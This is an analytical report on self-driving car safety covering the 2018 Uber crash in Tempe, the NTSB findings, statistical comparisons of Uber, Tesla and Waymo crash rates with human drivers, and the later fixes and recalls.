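The Volvo had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. In May, Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report gives more specific reasons from both Uber and Volvo. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

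Uber's replacement was in some respects weaker than the Volvo system it had disabled. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations, the SUV slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

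Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated slowdown also seems to exceed the system's stated limits. Volvo designed the system to handle pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and to reduce speed by up to 28 mph. The SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the brakes would have come on, so slowing to under 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph.

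Independent tests support the weaker claim that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, which is also what the NTSB concluded. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In Euro NCAP's tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

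The warning alone might have helped. The operator looked up about one second before impact, and a chime 2.5 seconds before impact could have made her look up sooner.

### One operator and a phone

Uber banned phone use and told its operators to watch the road with their hands above the wheel and one foot above the brake. Before leaving the garage that evening, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the center console. A television show streamed on her account throughout the trip. She looked down toward the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

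Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet where operators logged unusual events. But the tablet's data show that she hadn't used it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

An attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though this was easier because the officer was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB used a shorter distance, starting where the SUV came out of a curve, 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped before reaching Herzberg.

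The NTSB's estimate looks cautious. Braking at 0.92 g, the SUV needed about 22 meters to stop and had 74 available, which left roughly 2.6 seconds to react. But the forensic consultant Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would still have hit the pedestrian. She was wearing a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and few drivers would expect someone to walk into their path there. She becomes visible on the SUV's video only two seconds before impact, although investigators found that a person could see considerably farther than the camera at that hour.

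Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then removed the second person and gave the remaining operator a tablet that made logging easier. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per vehicle let it run more vehicles. The operator had to look away from the road to log events, and nobody was in the next seat to notice a hazard or object if the operator used a phone.

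Supervisors could have caught the phone use on video. They said they spot-checked recordings at random, but Uber couldn't document how often, and checks usually followed a report of a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Its policy called for firing anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

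Uber's test program had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite lacking experience in safety management. Uber said it did have safety policies and procedures. Its company values included "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", according to IEEE Spectrum.

Arizona officials asked very little of the companies testing self-driving vehicles. The governor had created an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without making testing much safer. Neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected safety information from the companies.

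### Who caused the crash?

In November 2019, the NTSB found by a 3–0 vote that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the Board traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgment of the approaching car. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away,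 but the median also had a decorative brick design that looked like a path leading to the road.

Green calls it astonishing that the Board explained at length why people can't supervise reliable machines for long, and then named the supervisor, Vasquez, as the probable cause. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Green argues that nobody could watch the same road attentively for that many laps, and that Uber had far more time, money and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did. He suggests that safety agencies tend to blame whoever had the last chance to avoid an accident. Jalopnik's *Uber Got Off Easy* complained that the findings spread responsibility so widely that Uber's poor safety culture became one cause among many.

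The Board's record supports part of this objection. It had included Autopilot's design in the probable cause of the Culver City crash, but in Tempe it didn't list the software's failure as a contributing factor, only Uber's management of the risk. The Board may have left the software out because it focused on the safeguards around unfinished software. But Uber chose those safeguards, so that reasoning would make the company at least as responsible as the operator.

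Other parts of Green's argument are weaker. He says that Vasquez could expect a timely request to take over, but that is a feature of Level 3 systems, and Uber had told its operators to watch the road constantly. Complacency also explains a wandering mind better than it explains a show that was already streaming when the trip began, and the NTSB called Vasquez's longest look away from the road deliberate.

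A different operator might have prevented this crash, but the next distracted operator would have been using the same software, still without a backup. The Board seems to have recognized this, since it addressed its six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials, and Uber, and none concerned individual operators.

In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez, which Green thinks was wrong.

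### What warning did the record give?

By the time of the crash, Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every run was a full lap. Those miles tested the vehicles for this kind of crash only to the extent that people crossed in front of them away from a crosswalk, especially at night, and nobody has published how often that happened. The city counted 66 pedestrians near the crash site in 24 hours in June 2018, and a concert nearby had probably raised the number. An SUV could therefore pass that spot thousands of times and seldom meet anyone in the road.

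Uber's crash records didn't reveal the problem either. They list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving vehicles in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped it | 8 |
| The test vehicle hit something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged it while it was stopped | 2 |

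In one of the two cases where the test vehicle hit something, an operator swerved away from an oncoming car and struck a parked one. In the other, the vehicle struck a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane into its own lane. The second case is slightly similar to the Tempe crash because both involved an obstacle at the edge of the lane, but Uber would not have learned much about pedestrians from one post.

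The 25 rear-end crashes are harder to interpret. The rear driver is usually at fault, but a test vehicle that brakes unexpectedly is also easier to hit. If Uber's vehicles often braked this way, it would help explain why the company worried so much about false alarms. This is a guess, because the published records don't show how the test vehicles were moving.

On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit and other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. He added that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting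 things every 15,000 miles", as quoted by Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*.

Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in one month, while the official list has 37 for a year and a half. The two accounts also differ on the cause, since the list mostly shows other drivers running into Uber's cars. Miller may have counted damage from when people were driving, or scrapes too minor for the list, or Uber's records may have been incomplete. His account has some support because, according to Fortune (2018), The Information checked his claims with current and former employees.

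According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and described a car that had driven on the sidewalk. Takeovers are a better warning than crashes because they include failures that a person caught in time, though cautious operators also take over when they don't need to. On an 11.2-mile loop, Miller's rate would mean roughly 4 to 11 takeovers per lap. That makes it harder to argue that Vasquez became inattentive because the software hardly ever failed, unless most takeovers were trivial or this well-practiced route was easier than the others. But if the rate was roughly right, Uber had good reason not to depend on a single person's attention.

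NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a statement attached to the Board's report that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". That is fair for the human failure, since Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, but too strong for the software's specific failure, which nothing in the published crash list would have revealed. Miller's email had proposed putting a second person back in each vehicle, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber did so when it resumed testing that December.

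## Were the cars less safe than human drivers?

Uber's test fleet was probably less safe than human drivers, though a single death is weak evidence. For Autopilot, the public data were too poor to tell. The crash investigations explained why the cars failed but not how often, so they couldn't show whether the cars were less safe than people. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads in 3.24 trillion miles of driving, or 1.13 for every 100 million miles, according to figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A thorough report on almost any of those deaths would also have listed avoidable mistakes. A fair comparison needs crash rates for both the machine and people, on similar roads and with the same definition of a crash.

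### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the human death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. A car with that rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − F, and through n miles with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as the miles add up, so a long record without deaths becomes hard to explain unless the car is safer than that. Kalra and Paddock asked for 95 percent confidence, which means that a car no safer than people would have only a 5 percent chance of such a record:

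(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Even 275 million miles of driving would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they were better would take many more miles, unless the difference is large.

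| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

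Crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can measure crash rates much sooner. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car could rarely scrape other cars in traffic and still fail to detect a truck crossing a highway.

### One death in a few million miles

Uber's vehicles had driven up to about 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop. The whole fleet had gone farther, probably a few million miles. Suppose the total was 3 million. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths would have been

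3,000,000 × 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.033

Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−expected number), which here is 3.2 percent, or about 1 in 31. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have been unlucky, but not extraordinarily so, to have a death this early.

One can also reverse the calculation to find which death rates are compatible with exactly one death. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected deaths. The chance of at least one death would be under 2.5 percent if the expected number were below this range, as would the chance of at most one death if it were above. Dividing these limits by the miles driven gives an interval for the rate.

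| Assumed miles | Chance of at least one death at the human rate | Estimated deaths per 100 million miles | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560,000 (Tempe loop only) | 0.6% | 179 | 4.5 to 995 |
| 2 million | 2.2% | 50 | 1.3 to 279 |
| 3 million | 3.2% | 33 | 0.8 to 186 |
| 5 million | 5.3% | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |

A common shortcut based on the bell curve would put the lower limit below zero, which is impossible. Kalra and Paddock reserved it for cases with more than 30 expected failures, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns that it is inaccurate when crashes are few.

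The human rate of 1.09 lies outside the interval for 2 million miles but inside the one for 3 million. The result is statistically significant only if the fleet drove less than about 2.3 million miles, and its actual mileage is uncertain. At 3 million miles, the data are consistent with anything from a fleet slightly safer than human drivers to one 170 times as deadly.

The national death rate may also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways, where deaths per mile are lower, and Uber was testing on city streets. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' crashes off the freeways in and around four cities. Their totals work out to about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Uber's chance of at least one fatal crash in 3 million miles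 rises to 6.4 percent. Choosing a narrower category after seeing the crash can make any accident look significant. Counting only human drivers' crashes with pedestrians at night, for example, would make Uber's fleet look worse.

Uber was chosen for this calculation only because the death happened. Several companies were testing cars at the time, and the chance that at least one of them would have an early death was higher than the chance for any particular company, so the crash is weaker evidence against Uber than the 3.2 percent figure suggests.

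The death made it hard to defend the claim that Uber's cars and operators together were already far safer than human drivers. If their death rate had been a tenth of the human rate, they would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing someone within 3 million miles. But the best evidence that the fleet was unsafe comes from the causes of the crash. The braking rules and the weak supervision of operators applied on every trip, and investigators could establish both without knowing the mileage.

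Tesla made the opposite argument, based on a single death. Its June 2016 statement on the Williston crash said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot use, compared with one every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. The exact confidence interval for one death in 130 million miles runs from 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so Autopilot's death rate could have been far below the national rate or about four times as high.

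### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

When it closed its Williston inquiry in January 2017, NHTSA (2017) stated that the Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The agency had counted only crashes that set off an airbag, and it published the before and after rates without the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate them. Musk tweeted the finding the same day (Fortune, 2017), and Tesla still cited it after the Mountain View crash.

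Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data and received them in November 2018, almost two years after the announcement. The firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that the drop came largely from how NHTSA handled missing mileage.

Many of the cars received Autosteer through a software update after their owners had started driving them. For each car, Tesla supplied the last recorded mileage before the update and the first one after it. If the two differed, the exact mileage at installation was unknown, and NHTSA left out the miles in between. For about a third of the cars, the earlier number was missing, and NHTSA counted the crashes before Autosteer but none of the miles driven in that period.

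| Cars | Crashes and miles before Autosteer | Crashes and miles after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million | −39% |
| 5,714 with mileage at installation known | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million | +59% |
| 8,881 with a gap between the two readings | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million | −55% |
| 14,260 with the earlier reading missing | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million | Unknown |
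| 14,791 apparently sold with Autosteer | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million | Unknown |

(The remaining 135 cars had other gaps in their data and few crashes.)

About 59 million miles went uncounted in the group with a gap between mileage readings. The crash rate for these cars rose by about 61 percent if they drove all of those miles before the update, but fell by about 77 percent if they drove them all afterward. Quality Control Systems found that the missing miles were concentrated among cars with few recorded miles before the update, which suggests that NHTSA had overstated the earlier crash rate.

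The 59 percent increase in the complete group isn't trustworthy either. It rests on 96 crashes, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from a 4 percent increase to more than a doubling. In the firm's statistical model, cars driven farther were less likely to crash, which the firm treated as a possible sign of bad data. The method also left out cars scrapped before Autosteer became available. Some of those cars had presumably crashed, so omitting them makes the period before Autosteer look safer than it was.

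Even perfect mileage records wouldn't have isolated the effect of Autopilot. NHTSA's rates covered all driving after installation, whether or not the driver had switched Autopilot on. Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, and some of the miles before Autosteer were driven without them. NHTSA could have compared these cars with the same models without the Autopilot package, but it didn't ask Tesla for their records. By May 2018, the agency had called its assessment "cursory".

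An independent study of insurance claims gave a more modest result. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13 percent fewer collision claims, according to Quality Control Systems. Collision claims mostly cover damage to the owner's own car. The institute found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. This is some evidence that the package prevented minor crashes, but the study doesn't show whether drivers were using Autopilot when they crashed or avoided crashing.

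### Tesla's safety reports

In October 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly safety figures. In the first report, Tesla counted one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on, and one for every 1.92 million miles in Teslas with it off. It gave the American average as one crash every 492,000 miles.

By these figures, Teslas went almost four times as far between crashes as the average car even with Autopilot off. Autopilot can't explain that difference, which presumably comes from newer cars, different drivers, different roads and different ways of counting crashes. The same factors also affect the even larger gap between Autopilot and the national average.

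Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes some of these problems but leaves the biggest one, the difference in road type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles in cities, with or without Autopilot. If drivers do 90 percent of their Autopilot miles on highways but only 30 percent of their manual miles, they will crash once every 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and once every 1.3 million without it. Autopilot would appear to cut the crash rate by more than half, even though it had no effect on safety.

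Drivers tend to take over when rain, roadworks or confusing traffic makes driving harder, which leaves Autopilot with the easier miles. Autopilot's crash rate also excludes every mistake that a driver corrected in time to prevent a crash.

The definition of a crash matters just as much. The national figure relies mainly on crashes reported to the police, while Tesla counted events that its cars detected. Abraham and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when they studied incident records based on news reports. They calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which looks slightly better than the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. But they advised caution, partly because their incidents included near misses and software anomalies that human drivers wouldn't report to the police.

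Tesla now publishes reports on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also steers on city streets but remains a driver-assistance system. The company promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a blogger and persistent critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's methods understate crashes and that its record is getting worse. The blog reports that federal records for January to September 2026 list 414 airbag crashes off the highway in Teslas using driver assistance, up 186 percent in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent.

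According to the blog, crashes grew faster than miles. That would be a warning sign, but part of the cause could be a shift toward city streets, whose share of FSD miles grew from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. The crash figures may also include drivers using the older Autopilot, while the mileage shares cover only FSD, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable crash rate.

The records on deaths are even harder to interpret. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, and on how much of the federal records is redacted. A system can be on in a crash that another driver caused, and readers can't check who was at fault when the description is redacted. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large share of driver-assistance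 crash reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The best evidence that an automated driving system can be safer than people comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, so outside researchers can calculate its crash rate.

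Any comparison still has to account for differences in how crashes are reported. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, and about two-thirds of those that cause injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report practically any contact. One report described a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

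Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They began with 1,692 records, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, which left 736. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

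Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. In the table below, a ratio of 0.32 means Waymo's rate was 32 percent of the human rate.

| Crash | Waymo's count | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
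| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the numbers for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to show anything. The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer, because human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and would have a one in three chance of having none.

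Hughes (2026) emphasized in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Reading short, partly redacted descriptions is subjective. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a crash, a choice unfavorable to Waymo, and checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the records. Such signs appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the rest.

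A more serious concern is that Waymo may have driven a much larger share of its miles on slow streets than human drivers did, which could explain some of its advantage, particularly in avoiding injuries. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because nobody had published the miles driven by speed limit. Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

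Differences in police reporting may partly explain why Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 percent below the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. For injury crashes, the reductions were similar, at about 76 percent in San Francisco and 81 percent in Phoenix. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000, so human drivers in San Francisco may look better because fewer of their minor crashes reach the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent above the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes.

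Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with human drivers in general, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the better safety equipment in newer cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

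Waymo's own researchers have found similar results as the mileage has grown. In 2024 they compared 7.1 million miles with human benchmarks and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

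Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which means about 3 instead of the 57 or so implied by the published benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. The exact reduction is uncertain because the count is so small, but it would be at least 84 percent if the benchmark is right. The company also reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, a group for which the IIHS sample was too small.

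These figures come from Waymo, which benefits from them, and *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. But researchers using federal reports, police records and insurance claims have all found large reductions. All of these methods would have to be badly wrong for Waymo to be only as safe as an average driver.

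The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet involved in no deaths. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance, at their rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The evidence that Waymo prevents serious injuries is strong, and it would be surprising if deaths didn't fall too, but measuring by how much will take far more driving.

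None of this applies to other companies. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, which can show what a system is relatively bad at but not how often it crashes.

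### Tesla's robotaxis in 2026

Tesla now also runs robotaxis without a human driver, but its published record is much shorter than Waymo's. In July 2026, its AI chief told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

The significance of this record depends on what "notable" means. If it means a crash that people would report to the police, human drivers in the IIHS cities would have had about 1.5 such crashes in that distance, and a 21 percent chance of none. If it means a crash with an injury, they would have had a 57 percent chance of none. Many ordinary drivers would therefore also have a perfect record over 380,000 miles, and such a record provides almost no evidence about the risk of death.

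Tesla's Cybercab, a vehicle designed as a robotaxi, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. But the details in Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* make the total less alarming. Four of the crashes happened during driverless robotaxi service, at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver in the car.

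Low-speed crashes can reveal a fault, such as a blind spot close to the car, but they shouldn't be compared with police-reported human crashes unless someone first checks how serious they were, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. The test crashes belong in a separate count because a person was supervising. The remaining four minor crashes, over an unstated number of miles, are too little evidence to say whether the Cybercab is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

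Some unsafe behavior is common enough to measure without waiting for crashes. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It listed four reported incidents and no crashes, in a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla could use its logs to measure how often its cars speed in these zones, and a few thousand trips through them would give a usable rate.

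## Were the faults behind the crashes fixed?

Uber fixed nearly every fault the NTSB had named, but it sold its self-driving unit before the cars had driven enough to show whether the repairs worked. Tesla changed Autopilot more slowly. It tightened its checks on drivers, but its cars kept hitting obstacles that an attentive driver could have avoided, and its newer software has introduced faults that Autopilot didn't have in 2018.

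### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed on December 20, 2018. The NTSB recorded the changes Uber had made by then.

| Fault in Tempe | Change |
|---|---|
| Software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed | It keeps all earlier positions |
| Software didn't expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Crossing there is a possible goal |
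| One-second delay before emergency braking | Removed |
| Hard braking only if it would prevent the collision | Hard braking to soften an impact as well |
| Deceleration could change by only 5 m/s³ | Limit raised to 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | Left on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency |
| One operator, whose video supervisors rarely checked | Two operators, and a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

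The braking changes would have helped even if the software had recognized the danger as late as it did. With the new limit, the brakes reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Over the remaining 22 meters, this would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 24 mph.

Uber also tested the new predictions by simulating the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 meters away and predicted that she would cross. The simulated SUV began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle pedestrians who behave differently.

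Road testing didn't add much evidence. In November 2019, Uber was still driving only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber reported that removing the one-second delay had not caused more false alarms, but it had considered the delay necessary when it was testing at up to 45 mph.

The new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and it sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. This system would probably have caught Vasquez's long looks away from the road before the crash. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, let any employee ask for a halt to testing, and set up a safety department separate from the developers. In May 2019, Uber expected to need another four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

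Uber didn't keep the unit that long. In December 2020, it agreed to hand the unit over to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The repairs were therefore never tested over as much driving as came before the crash.

The criminal case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

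### Tesla's checks on drivers

In 2017, the NTSB asked carmakers to monitor drivers better and limit their systems to suitable conditions. Tesla still had not formally responded four years later, as the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, pointed out in an October 2021 letter to Elon Musk.

Tesla made some changes without answering. It said in 2019 that it had adjusted the intervals between its warnings since the Culver City crash. In May 2021 it began using the camera inside the Model 3 and Model Y to monitor drivers. This addressed the torque sensor's main weakness, but many older Teslas don't have the camera. Tesla also still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not been designed for.

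NHTSA finally entered the dispute because of crashes into emergency vehicles. In August 2021 it opened an investigation of 11 crashes at scenes where police, firefighters or road crews were working. The earliest was the Culver City crash. The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of these because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated.

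In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA placed the emergency-vehicle crashes in this group. The Washington Times (2024) reported that another 145 happened on slippery roads. In the last 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said that the gap had led to foreseeable misuse. This was close to what the NTSB had argued since 2017, but very different from NHTSA's position in June 2020. NHTSA did not change its position after the Culver City crash alone, but after a pattern of similar crashes, more than three years after the first.

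### Did the 2023 recall work?

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla didn't accept NHTSA's analysis, but conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a five-part software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
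|---|---|---|
| A driver turns the wheel slightly, Autosteer stops, and the driver doesn't notice | An optional setting stops the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
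| Drivers ignore warnings | A one-week ban after Autopilot has cut out three or five times | Warnings have to escalate repeatedly first |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, as fixed by the end of 2025. For a conventional recall, that would be close to a complete success, because a new part usually removes the defect. But this update was meant to change how drivers behave, so it could be installed in every car and still not work.

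Within months of the recall, in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) noted that the earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. By the time the inquiry opened, 20 cars with the update had crashed in the same ways as before. Nine had hit something in front of them, six had lost grip and five had crashed after an accidental steering override.

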